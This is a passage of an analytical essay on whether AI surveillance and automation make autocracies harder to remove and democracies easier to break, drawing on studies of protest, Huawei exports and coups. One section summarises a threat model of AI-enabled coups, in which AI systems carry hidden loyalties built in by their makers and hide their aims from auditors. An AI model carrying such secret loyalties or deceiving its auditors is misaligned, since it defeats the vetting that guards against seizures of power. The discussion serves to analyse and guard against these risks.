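The models so far treat each country separately, but regime changes come in waves, as in 2011. Nord and colleagues count 73 countries that were democratizing in 1992, soon after the end of the Cold War, and only 18 in 2012.

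Treating countries as independent makes forecasts too confident. With a at 2 percent and d at 1 percent, the expected number of democracies in 2040 is about 99, and under that assumption the actual number would usually fall within about ten of it. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of a good period for democracy everywhere, with a at 3 percent and d at 0.5 percent, or a bad one, with a at 1 percent and d at 1.5 percent. The average rates are the same, but there would be about 115 democracies in the good case and 82 in the bad one. An AI effect of 11 countries would be very hard to detect against that much variation.

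Some models of regime transitions treat countries as dependent on one another. *Simulating the Evolution of Global Democracy Levels* (Carlsen and Hegre, 2007) makes a country's chances of transition depend on its neighbours and simulates many countries together. Randahl's simulation goes further by including regional and global trends and updating every country each month. A regime change in one country can make others more likely nearby, which can lead to a wave. In 1,000 simulated histories starting in 1791, the number of waves was similar to the historical number, even though the model's rules stayed the same throughout.

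Randahl concludes that today's wave of autocratization could have come from a stable process. The evidence for this is mixed. About 31 percent of the simulations had a wave of autocratization after 2000, but only 1.4 percent had one as deep as the real one. A forecaster could reasonably take this as a sign that the underlying rates have changed. But researchers are studying this period because it looks unusual, and two centuries of history are likely to include some unusual period even if the rates stayed the same.

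The same simulation shows that a long-range forecast has to allow for a wide range of outcomes. Randahl ran it from 2024 to 2100 without any effect of AI, and in about a third of the runs the average level of democracy never got back above its 2010 peak.

AI could make countries move together, because many governments may adopt similar systems from the same few suppliers within a few years. If a simulation draws a separate AI effect for each country, most of the errors will cancel out across countries. It is safer to draw one shared effect for each simulated world and let countries vary around it.

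## Whether AI makes autocracies harder to remove

The size of the AI effect in such a simulation should depend on how autocracies fall. Software that helps the police find protest organisers does not stop an invading army, and software that monitors generals does not help a government that has run out of money. A forecaster therefore has to consider what AI could change about each way a regime can fall. Researchers have measured the effect of digital tools on protest and, with less success, on regime collapse. For coups, succession and war, forecasters have little to use except arguments and a few cases.

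### Protest

Mass protest needs people with a grievance, a way for them to learn that others share it, someone to organise them and, usually, a crowd too large to arrest. AI surveillance can help a government prevent the last three, though it doesn't remove the grievance. Software can find calls to march in posts and messages, so censors can delete them before many people see them. Cameras can show whom an organiser meets, so the police can detain a few dozen people the night before a march.

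Secret police did all this before computers, but they needed huge numbers of people. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, and few dictatorships could recruit and pay that large a share of their population. Many more can afford a surveillance system and a small trained staff to run it. Better information also helps the police because they can pick out particular organisers instead of beating everyone at a protest, which can bring more people out the next day.

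Frantz and colleagues estimated how digital repression affected protest in autocracies from 2001 to 2017. Their index of digital repression combines six expert ratings from V-Dem, which cover how far a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, filters and shuts down the internet, and has replaced ordinary social media with state-controlled platforms. In a typical year, an autocracy had a 58 percent chance of at least one protest of 50 people or more. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, cut that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points the following year.

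Because the model compares each regime mainly with itself at other times, the result can't simply reflect lasting differences between a country like North Korea and one like Kenya. It could still reflect other things that changed at the same time. In Cambodia, protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017 after the government tightened its control of the internet. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters, and many movements lose momentum anyway.

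The effect on whether any protest happened was strongest in the early 2000s and weakened later, while the effect on the number of protests, a reduction of 6 to 10 percent, grew. The number of protests probably matters more for a regime's survival, since a single protest of 50 people rarely brings down a regime.

These figures are only a rough guide to AI, because the index also covers crude methods that don't need machine learning, such as switching off the internet or mobile networks. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, used more digital repression than their technical capacity would suggest.

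### Facial recognition in China and Huawei's exports

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied AI more directly by matching 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, so they seem to have been using it.

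It is harder to establish whether facial recognition worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't influence. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police had already acquired more facial recognition. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, which makes it less likely that technologically advanced places were just calmer.

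This is the best evidence that AI helps an autocracy suppress unrest, but only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The police also bought cameras and changed their staff when they adopted the software, so the effect may come from all of these changes together. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

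The number of protests in China has kept rising anyway. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, and points out that cameras don't resolve complaints about unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water. The two findings are compatible, since protest might have risen faster without the cameras, which the trend alone would not show. A forecaster who looked only at the cameras' effect might expect few protests in China.

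Noam Yuchtman, one of the economists behind the Chinese study, told IEEE Spectrum that only future work could show whether AI strengthens autocracy outside China's local police forces (*China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*). Research on Chinese exports offers part of an answer. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) examined 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each recipient, they used data from countries without such projects to predict how digital repression would have developed without Huawei's projects, then compared that prediction with what happened.

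In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring rose by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of it. There was no clear effect in democracies. The ratings came from V-Dem's experts, who might have assumed that a country with many Chinese engineers was spying on its citizens. But Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect on the ratings, which counts against that explanation.

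Uganda is one example of a government using the equipment for repression. Its police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. They then asked Huawei engineers, who shared an office with them, for help operating it, and the engineers helped them read encrypted messages and track Wine's location.

Autocrats evidently use the equipment they buy. But Carter and Carter measured repression, not the survival of regimes, so their study doesn't establish that the equipment keeps autocrats in power. Tunisia was one of the larger recipients under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, and protesters overthrew his regime in 2011. The equipment was also mostly ordinary telecommunications infrastructure, much less capable than current AI.

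Researchers disagree about whether AI will matter more in China or in the countries that buy its AI tools. Carrozza and colleagues expect the larger effect in the buying countries, because China already had neighbourhood committees and informants everywhere, while governments without them can now buy a ready-made substitute. But Carter and Carter note that several governments imported such tools and then struggled to use them. AI that takes less skill to operate would remove some of that difficulty, so newer exports may be more effective than older ones suggest.

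### Spoiled data and false alarms

When a government punishes criticism, people hide what they think, which makes the data its AI learns from less reliable. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Using an experiment and data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that an AI censor became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people reveal their real opinions, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

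Yang's argument applies much better to reading opinions than to recognising faces, since people can disguise an opinion more easily than a face. It may also apply less to today's language models. Developers train them on text from around the world, including places where people mock their leaders freely, so a model might recognise a veiled joke about a president without many local examples. The model still couldn't detect an opinion that nobody has written down or said aloud.

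In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that even with good data, a system that scores people for political risk faces a tradeoff in where to set the threshold for police action. A high threshold misses real opponents, while a low one flags many innocent people, which angers them and swamps the police with useless leads. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but wrongly flags thousands of others.

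They add that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. This claim is too strong because more capable systems can make fewer errors, which reduces false alarms in proportion. The table assumes the system catches all ten.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number per million scanned | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
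| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

A government can also check every alarm before acting on it. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that human review creates a bottleneck, and a police department would need a long time to review 10,000 files, but an AI system could read them much faster. If this second check wrongly confirmed only 1 percent of the innocent people, 100 of the original 10,000 would remain. In practice more would remain, because the two checks would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a teacher who organises parents against a polluting factory as a dissident.

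A better version of the objection is that police can't detect intentions people haven't formed yet, and many people who join an uprising had no plan to do so a week earlier. People can also avoid surveillance by leaving their phones at home or using code words. Local officials have reasons to distort their reports, hiding unrest or exaggerating threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. AI is therefore much better at tracking known opponents than at identifying new ones.

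China's covid controls show the harm that mistakes and abuse can do. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and some made political demands. On 7 December the government lifted many of the restrictions.

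Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of control, and it did fail to prevent protest. But in a forecast of regime collapse, it counts as a year in which the regime survived. The government eased its covid policy in response, then detained some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened. A regime can make many mistakes with its surveillance and stay in power if it can still back down and its police still obey.

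### Coups and defections at the top

A coup needs people with access to weapons who can find and trust one another. Rulers have traditionally made this harder by promoting loyal but mediocre officers over able ones, which makes both the army and the government worse. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), a summary of an article written with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes two ways AI might free rulers from this trade-off. They could use it to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them.

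Gunitsky gives the example of Zero Trust, a Chinese anti-corruption system that compared records across more than 150 official databases and identified 8,700 officials suspected of embezzling money or favouring relatives. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring. The technology could find misconduct, but the government still needed the cooperation of the officials being monitored.

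False alarms are less of a problem when a ruler monitors senior officers than when the ruler monitors the whole population. If the system wrongly flags 1 percent of 500 officers, that is five people, few enough to investigate properly. But each mistake is more dangerous, because arresting a loyal general could convince the others that they are next and should act against the ruler first.

Close monitoring could also stop quieter resistance. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats with AI will find and remove bureaucrats who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate. This would matter most before a crisis, because officials who can no longer stall safely have fewer options between obeying and openly rebelling.

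The main objection is that the ruler depends on the engineers who run the system. Gunitsky compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which came to choose emperors itself. Engineers decide which warnings reach the ruler, and during a mutiny like the mercenary Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, they could delay an alert by a few hours. The ruler can't easily judge their work or replace them. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia gave technology workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription to keep them in the country.

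However, engineers have no troops. They can cut off a ruler's information, but someone with weapons still has to take his place. Engineers are most dangerous when allied with a general or a security chief, which is also a reason for a ruler not to let any one agency control the AI system.

Most autocracies can't build the most capable AI systems and will have to rent them. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government's operations within two years, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate its largest data centre. Rulers have used foreign guards for centuries to protect them from their own subjects, because foreigners have few local allies to plot with. But a foreign government can order an AI supplier to stop its service. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and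 the company switched them off for everyone until the end of the month.

AI probably lowers the risk of a coup when several agencies share control of it and watch each other, as a ruling party might arrange, but it could raise the risk when one security chief controls it. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Whether soldiers and police obey

Iran had AI-driven cameras on its streets to detect women who broke the dress code, but the cameras did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, which enough armed men were willing to carry out. The regime used live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed 30,000.

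Regimes often fall when their security forces are no longer willing to defend them. In Sudan in 2019, generals removed Omar al-Bashir after months of protest. The datasets usually record these endings as protests or coups, so refusal by the security forces has no separate hazard and instead affects how likely a protest is to succeed.

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing". An AI system can identify a protester, but someone still has to make the arrest, and that person may shirk, disobey or change sides. Monitoring solves part of this problem, because a commander can punish a policeman if body cameras and location data show that he let a suspect go. But if 10,000 soldiers stay in their barracks, the ruler already knows, and better information doesn't give him a force to send against them.

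Automated enforcement would be a more direct answer, and a mild form of it already exists. In China, a red Covid health code restricted people's movements without an officer at the door, and a government could block a bank card or a train ticket in the same way. These measures work on people who stay at home to protect what they have, but they do much less against a crowd already outside the palace.

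To replace soldiers and police, a ruler would need machines that use force. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* lists automated violence as one way AI could strengthen authoritarian rule. The machines would have to tell targets apart in a crowd, keep working when people sabotage them, and hold streets and buildings for weeks. They would also need fuel, ammunition and repairs, which people currently provide.

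Some writers doubt that AI will ever replace everyone who works for a government. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities, doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Gunitsky also thinks AI systems will need human staff for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

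Even partial automation can help a ruler, however. Suppose he needs 20,000 of his 100,000 soldiers and police to clear the capital, but only 10,000 will shoot, so he falls. If armed drones and automated checkpoints reduce the number he needs to 5,000, he survives, although his forces are no more loyal than before. Lian's objection therefore gets weaker with each job that a machine takes over.

Each of the remaining 5,000 would have more power, and they might use it to demand more money or to install someone else. Automation would then have reduced the danger of mass refusal but increased the danger from a small group. Many rulers would still be better off, because 5,000 people are easier to pay, watch and flatter than 100,000.

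The people who remain may also be less likely to refuse. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by governments, including Israel's Lavender and the policing platform in China's Xinjiang region. A recurring problem was that users did not follow the rules meant to keep a human in control, so the human check was mostly a formality. Someone who approves a list of names on a screen all day may never have to decide whether to refuse an order, as a soldier facing a crowd does.

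AI models might refuse to help an autocrat stay in power, as Anthropic's principles require of Claude. The autocrat could avoid that by using an openly available model and training it not to refuse.

If machines replace a large part of the security forces, research on past protests will be a poor guide to whether future ones succeed. Protests might stay as common as they are today but stop bringing down governments, and an analyst who tracked only the number of protests would see no effect of AI.

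### Elections

Many autocracies hold elections that the ruler can lose. AI can help him tailor propaganda to each voter, fake damaging recordings of his opponents and work out where a little money would buy the most votes. It can also make his threats more believable. In Venezuela, the Chinese company ZTE helped the government build a national identity card that records voting behaviour, party membership and social media use. According to Carter and Carter, the government appeared to be using the card to direct state resources to loyalists.

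A ruler who knew his real level of support could also avoid holding an election at the wrong time. But Yang's dilemma matters a lot here, because people who are afraid to criticise him will also lie to his pollsters, and the resulting forecast could make him overconfident.

Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, lost the 2021 election even though his security forces had used Huawei's help to intercept journalists' encrypted messages, track the journalists down and arrest them. Spying on journalists doesn't change millions of votes, and falsifying the count requires many local officials to cooperate. If AI takes over the counting, falsifying it will require the cooperation of fewer people.

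Opponents can use AI too, for example to compare thousands of photographed tally sheets with the official result. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, a discussion published by Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects AI to resemble social media, which sometimes helped people organise and sometimes helped governments repress them. Which side gains will depend partly on who has access to AI. A ruler can ban a foreign model or cut off the internet on election night, but the opposition can't cut off the ruler's access.

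### Succession, economic failure and war

A ruler's death is dangerous for an autocracy because everyone else has arranged their loyalties around that ruler. AI surveillance of the elite could help an heir stay in power through the first few weeks by making it riskier for rivals to meet. It might also make rulers more willing to name a capable heir in advance, since they could check whether the heir was planning to take over early.

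But a new ruler has to take over the surveillance system. If only the old ruler could control it, his death could start a fight over access to it as well as over who rules. A party with rules for handing over control would have less trouble than a personalist regime, which is also the kind most likely to end with its leader. AI might therefore help autocracies most where succession is already fairly safe. Iran managed the succession from Ali to Mojtaba Khamenei in the middle of a war, probably more because of its existing institutions than because of any software.

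Economic failure threatens a regime because it creates grievances and leaves the ruler unable to pay his supporters. AI surveillance may bring in money, unlike a traditional secret police, which only costs money. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese facial-recognition firms had produced 48.6 percent more software, including commercial products, two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. They were also three times as likely to begin exporting. If AI went on to do much of a country's work, a ruler who controlled the data centres could live off their revenue, as other rulers live off oil, and would have less need for productive citizens who pay taxes.

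A country that rents its AI would send abroad much of the income it generates. Mass unemployment could also create grievances faster than the government could pay to relieve them. Officials could still lie to a government that uses AI. If a governor reports a good harvest that never happened, a computer model built on his figures will make the false report look more authoritative.

Domestic surveillance may catch some spies in wartime, but it can't stop a foreign army or an air strike like the one that killed Ali Khamenei. A regime that runs its police from a few data centres also gives its enemies obvious targets. Whether AI protects a regime in war depends on how its military AI compares with its enemies'. China might become harder to attack while a poorer autocracy becomes easier to overthrow, so there is no reason to assume that AI has the same effect on both.

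### Why less protest is not yet longer rule

Frantz and colleagues also tested whether digital repression goes with longer rule, using the survival model described earlier and the 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017.

| Comparison | Usual chance of collapse in a year | Difference with one more unit of digital repression |
|---|---|---|
| Between regimes | About 3.7% | About 1.3 points lower |
| Within the same regime over time | About 3.7% | Close to zero |

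Frantz and colleagues describe their results on survival as mixed. Their comparison between regimes seems to show a large effect, about a third of the total risk. The effect was closer to 1 point early in the period and closer to 2 points later. But this estimate comes from a flexible statistical method, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used either of two more common ones, a probit or a linear model. The comparison within regimes was not significant either.

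Preventing successful protests also cannot explain the whole 1.3-point drop, because protests ended only about 0.9 percent of autocracies a year in this period. Digital repression might also have prevented other endings, such as election defeats amid mass protest. A simpler explanation is that the regimes with the most digital repression were already unusually hard to remove. North Korea and Turkmenistan had the highest average scores, and both had crushed their oppositions before the internet was widely known there. However, Tunisia's old regime fell despite having the third-highest average score.

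The near-zero result within regimes is easier to reconcile with the findings on protest. If the share of years with a protest falls by 5 percentage points, from 58 to 53 percent, there are about 9 percent fewer such years. If successful protests became rarer by the same proportion, the yearly risk of collapse would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, far too little to detect with 41 collapses. So digital repression may have reduced protest while making almost no visible difference to how long regimes lasted.

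The real effect could be larger if digital tools are best at stopping the big, sustained movements that bring regimes down. It could also be smaller, because a ruler who prevents small protests loses a source of information. Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption, which helps the central government find bad officials before people blame the whole system. And where everyone pretends to be loyal, neither the ruler nor his opponents know how many people would join a revolt, so a sudden uprising may follow years of calm.

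Frantz and colleagues found that when regimes increased digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase too. In Egypt, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures. Targeted violence may protect a regime by removing people who would lead a future revolt, or it may make their followers more willing to revolt because they have less to lose. We can't tell from the protest figures which of these happens.

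This evidence supports forecasting that AI surveillance alone will slightly reduce an autocracy's hazard of removal, with a real chance that it will not reduce it at all. A much larger reduction would need a different cause, most plausibly a ruler needing far fewer people to use force on his behalf. The data from 2001 to 2017 contain no such ruler, so a forecaster has to estimate separately how likely one is to appear and how much safer he would be.

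## Whether AI makes democracies easier to break

If AI lets a leader use force with the help of fewer people, that leader could overthrow a democracy as well as protect an autocracy. Elected governments can also break a democracy slowly and without force. The slowest danger is that citizens may lose the military and economic importance that helped them win the vote. AI would change a different transition rate in each case.

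| Route | Rate that AI could change | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure of power | Chance that a democracy ends in a coup | Reasoning about systems that nobody has deployed |
| Gradual weakening by an elected government | Chance that a democracy starts to decline, and that the decline ends in breakdown | Case studies of current systems and a mathematical model without data |
| Loss of citizens' bargaining power | Chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy, and perhaps later the chance of breakdown | Historical data on wars, income and oil, extended to AI by analogy |

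Nobody appears to have measured AI's effect on any of these rates.

### Sudden seizure

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had disobeyed.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of protection. They assume that AI will surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and will control robots that can replace soldiers. They describe this as far beyond the AI available when they published in April 2025. With such AI, they think any of three developments could make a coup much easier, even in an established democracy.

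The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. Human soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which makes a coup riskier to attempt. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey him. If designers tell a system to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, it may obey an illegal order. A coup would not require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

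AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Governments normally vet the people and equipment they put in sensitive positions, and hidden loyalties would defeat that check. The head of an AI company, for instance, might have AI systems build a secret allegiance into their successors when few human engineers were left to notice. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover. It will stay easy to discover only if detection keeps pace with concealment, and auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

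Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Would-be dictators have usually faced rivals with similar resources, and raising a private army takes too many people to stay secret. A small group with much better AI than everyone else might avoid both obstacles, even if the armed forces used no AI. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and AI could replace the researchers who now share access to it.

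The argument about open loyalty seems the strongest of the three, because it assumes only a leader who wants obedient subordinates and an army in a hurry to automate. The risk from hidden loyalty is harder to assess because it depends on how well future audits work. Exclusive access becomes much less dangerous if several companies stay close to the frontier.

Safeguards could reduce all three risks. Forethought recommends that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, that armed forces buy from several independent suppliers, and that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. A determined leader might remove these safeguards, but they could still prevent some coups, because many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

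Historical coup rates are a poor guide to this risk. Svolik's finding that democracies become much safer from coups as they age comes from a period when every coup needed human soldiers. If that safety depends on soldiers' loyalty to the constitution, it could disappear when machines replace the soldiers. The danger would also be concentrated in the few countries that lead in AI or automate their armies first, so a forecaster should raise the estimated risk more for those democracies than for others.

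In a young democracy, automating the army could prevent coups. If Egypt's army had been automated and had obeyed only the elected president, the generals could not have overthrown him in 2013. But such an army would also have made it easier for him to cancel the next election.

### Gradual weakening by an elected government

An elected leader who wants to escape accountability needs help from officials. Prosecutors must bring cases against opponents, tax inspectors must audit them, and election administrators must accept rule changes that favour the government. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists several reasons American officials might refuse. The law protects them from punishment for rejecting an illegal order, a later government could prosecute them for obeying one, and they have their own moral and political views. The law professor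 Jack Goldsmith, quoted in Lawfare, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check" on executive officials.

An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of prison. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for government agents with no built-in commitment to the law, and argues that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

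Officials also expose abuses that they can't stop. The public learned about the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and about mass surveillance, because insiders such as Edward Snowden spoke up. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agencies to build AI systems that keep government secrets, which would give leaders a reason to use them for their most controversial work. Such systems could also act so quickly that they did the harm before a judge could issue an order.

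A shortage of staff also limits governments. Legislatures pass many more rules than officials can enforce, assuming that officials will ignore minor violations. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on presidential power, gives the example of an American military programme in which 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000. A government with that kind of help could enforce every rule against everyone, or search for violations only among its opponents. Rozenshtein thinks current technology, or technology a few years away, would make this possible.

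But an official who resists an elected government may be blocking a lawful policy that voters chose rather than defending democracy. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, describes the federal bureaucracy as very hard to govern, and more obedient AI could make it more responsive to elections. The same obedience would be dangerous under a leader who intended to stay in power whatever the result of the next election.

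Designers could give AI agents some ability to refuse instructions or report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that whistleblowing breaks rules, so it can't simply be treated as a useful accountability tool. Someone has to decide when an agent may break its instructions, and that may be the government that buys it. The paper also discusses the worry that digital systems could stop people from disobeying. A clerk who objects to a deportation can delay the paperwork, but not if software has already sent it.

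Evidence from systems in use is limited. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck. The researchers found some of the same weaknesses in democracies as in autocracies, including the use of administrative data for law enforcement and rules too weak to deter misuse. In fragmented systems, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody was clearly accountable. However, the researchers deliberately chose surveillance and policing systems with plenty of public documentation. Six such cases are not enough to establish how common these weaknesses are, or whether they have made any country less democratic.

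Research on city governments gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) finds that software takes over repetitive tasks, while people still interpret rules, supervise and handle exceptions. AI has so far reorganised officials' discretion more than it has removed it. Yet discretion can move to places outsiders can't easily see. If the power to refuse moves from fifty caseworkers to one software manager, a leader needs to replace only that manager to remove resistance.

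Governments also adopt software slowly. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites a federal inventory from April 2026 that lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. We can't tell from the total how many uses replaced an official who could have refused an order. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the following month that AI had yet to transform the executive branch.

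### When a new government inherits the safeguards

Slow adoption gives governments time to build oversight, such as standard criteria, written justifications and automatic records. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that some of this oversight could help a later government abuse its power.

Suppose a new president wants to turn a regulator against his opponents while appearing to follow the law. Without AI, he has to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them might leak the plan. If the agency uses AI to check whether its decisions are legal, his staff can submit a proposal, see why the system flagged it, rewrite it and try again. The more consistent the system is, the more they learn from each attempt.

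Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. Suppose each version of a harmful decision has a 1 percent chance of passing review and surviving long enough to matter. If the government can try ten versions in each of 20 offices, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent, so the figure is too high if a court that rejects one version would reject similar ones too. But Peterson notes that a trick that works in one agency may also work in others with similar software.

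The main version of the model combines this hidden route with open lawbreaking:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) · e^(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

F is the chance that a leader with autocratic aims, once in office, destroys the effective limits on his power. F₀ is the chance that he does so by openly breaking the law. The variable x is the share of official decisions that go through AI review, and s is how standardised that review is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant μ₀ covers legal-looking abuse that doesn't depend on AI, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the review system.

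Standardisation makes open lawbreaking easier to detect, which lowers F₀, but it also makes the system easier to learn. The table uses invented values, with μ₀ at 0 and η at 0.5.

| Standardisation of review | Chance that open lawbreaking succeeds | Total chance if AI reviews 20% of decisions | Total chance if AI reviews 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 20% | 24% | 35% |
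| Full | 10% | 19% | 40% |

At first, standardisation makes the country safer in both cases. Where AI reviews most decisions, however, going from half to full standardisation raises the total risk, because half standardisation already provides most of the protection against open lawbreaking, and further standardisation keeps making the hidden route easier.

In Peterson's model, records that courts and legislators can inspect reduce the risk, while predictable feedback to insiders increases it. A government could therefore keep the records but limit how many versions officials may submit, separate the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and help courts reverse abuses faster. These protections take longer to build than the software. The model also implies that a later democratic government may only partly undo a risky system, because rebuilding it is expensive.

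The result depends on stricter standards leaving plenty of legal grey areas to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that if standards shrink those areas fast enough, the danger can disappear. The model predicts that after a change of government, disputed actions will pass official review more often where AI review is widespread and standardised, but nobody has tested this. Even if the prediction is right, the leader in the model may keep holding elections, so V-Dem might record a decline in democracy without a breakdown.

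### Citizens' bargaining power

Democracy was rare for most of the five thousand years since the first states appeared. One explanation for its spread is that rulers came to need ordinary people. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research behind this idea. Governments needed citizens to fight in mass armies and pay for wars, and offered them the vote in return. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Industry also needed educated workers, which gave the rich a reason to accept public schooling and gave workers more bargaining power.

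If AI did most of the fighting and other work, rulers would have less reason to share power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that if a state depended less on its citizens' taxes and cooperation, it would lose less by taking power away from them. Strikes and protests would also put less pressure on it.

The history fits this theory only loosely. The Soviet Union had a mass army and an educated workforce for decades without becoming a democracy. India held its first national election in 1951–52 with a volunteer army and a mostly illiterate population. Britain ended conscription in the 1960s and the United States in the 1970s, and their citizens kept the vote. These last two cases suggest that a democracy may survive without the conditions that helped create it, although both governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes.

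Von Knebel concentrates on transitions that rulers started or assisted, and leaves out revolutions. *To Save Democracy, We Need Class Struggle* (2019), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the poor won democracy only by disrupting the lives of the rich. This account gives elites less credit for democracy, but it has similar implications for AI, because strikes disrupt very little if the workers are no longer needed.

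In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) puts more weight on what the rich could lose under democracy. The rich accept democracy more readily when incomes are fairly equal, when the country is rich enough that higher taxes hurt less, and when they can move their wealth abroad. In the decades after the Second World War, 75 percent of countries in the richest fifth were democracies, compared with 9 percent in the poorest two-fifths. On this view, AI could help democracy by making countries richer or harm it by making them more unequal. Boix expects elections to limit the harm in rich democracies, because parties compete to respond to workers who lose out. Poorer countries face more danger, because companies using robots could move factories back to rich countries, ending the growth that supports democracy.

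The most direct challenge to the bargaining theory comes from farming. Landowners have often opposed democracy because they wanted to keep control of cheap labour. Samuels and Thomson argue in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* that machines weakened this opposition by reducing the need for control. Employers' need for workers can give workers power, but it can also give employers a reason to coerce them, as happened under slavery and serfdom.

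Tractors are an imperfect comparison for AI, however, because farm workers who lost their jobs could move to cities, where factories needed them. If AI replaced workers almost everywhere, employers might stop caring about controlling labour, but citizens would have no other work that gave them bargaining power.

### What oil states suggest

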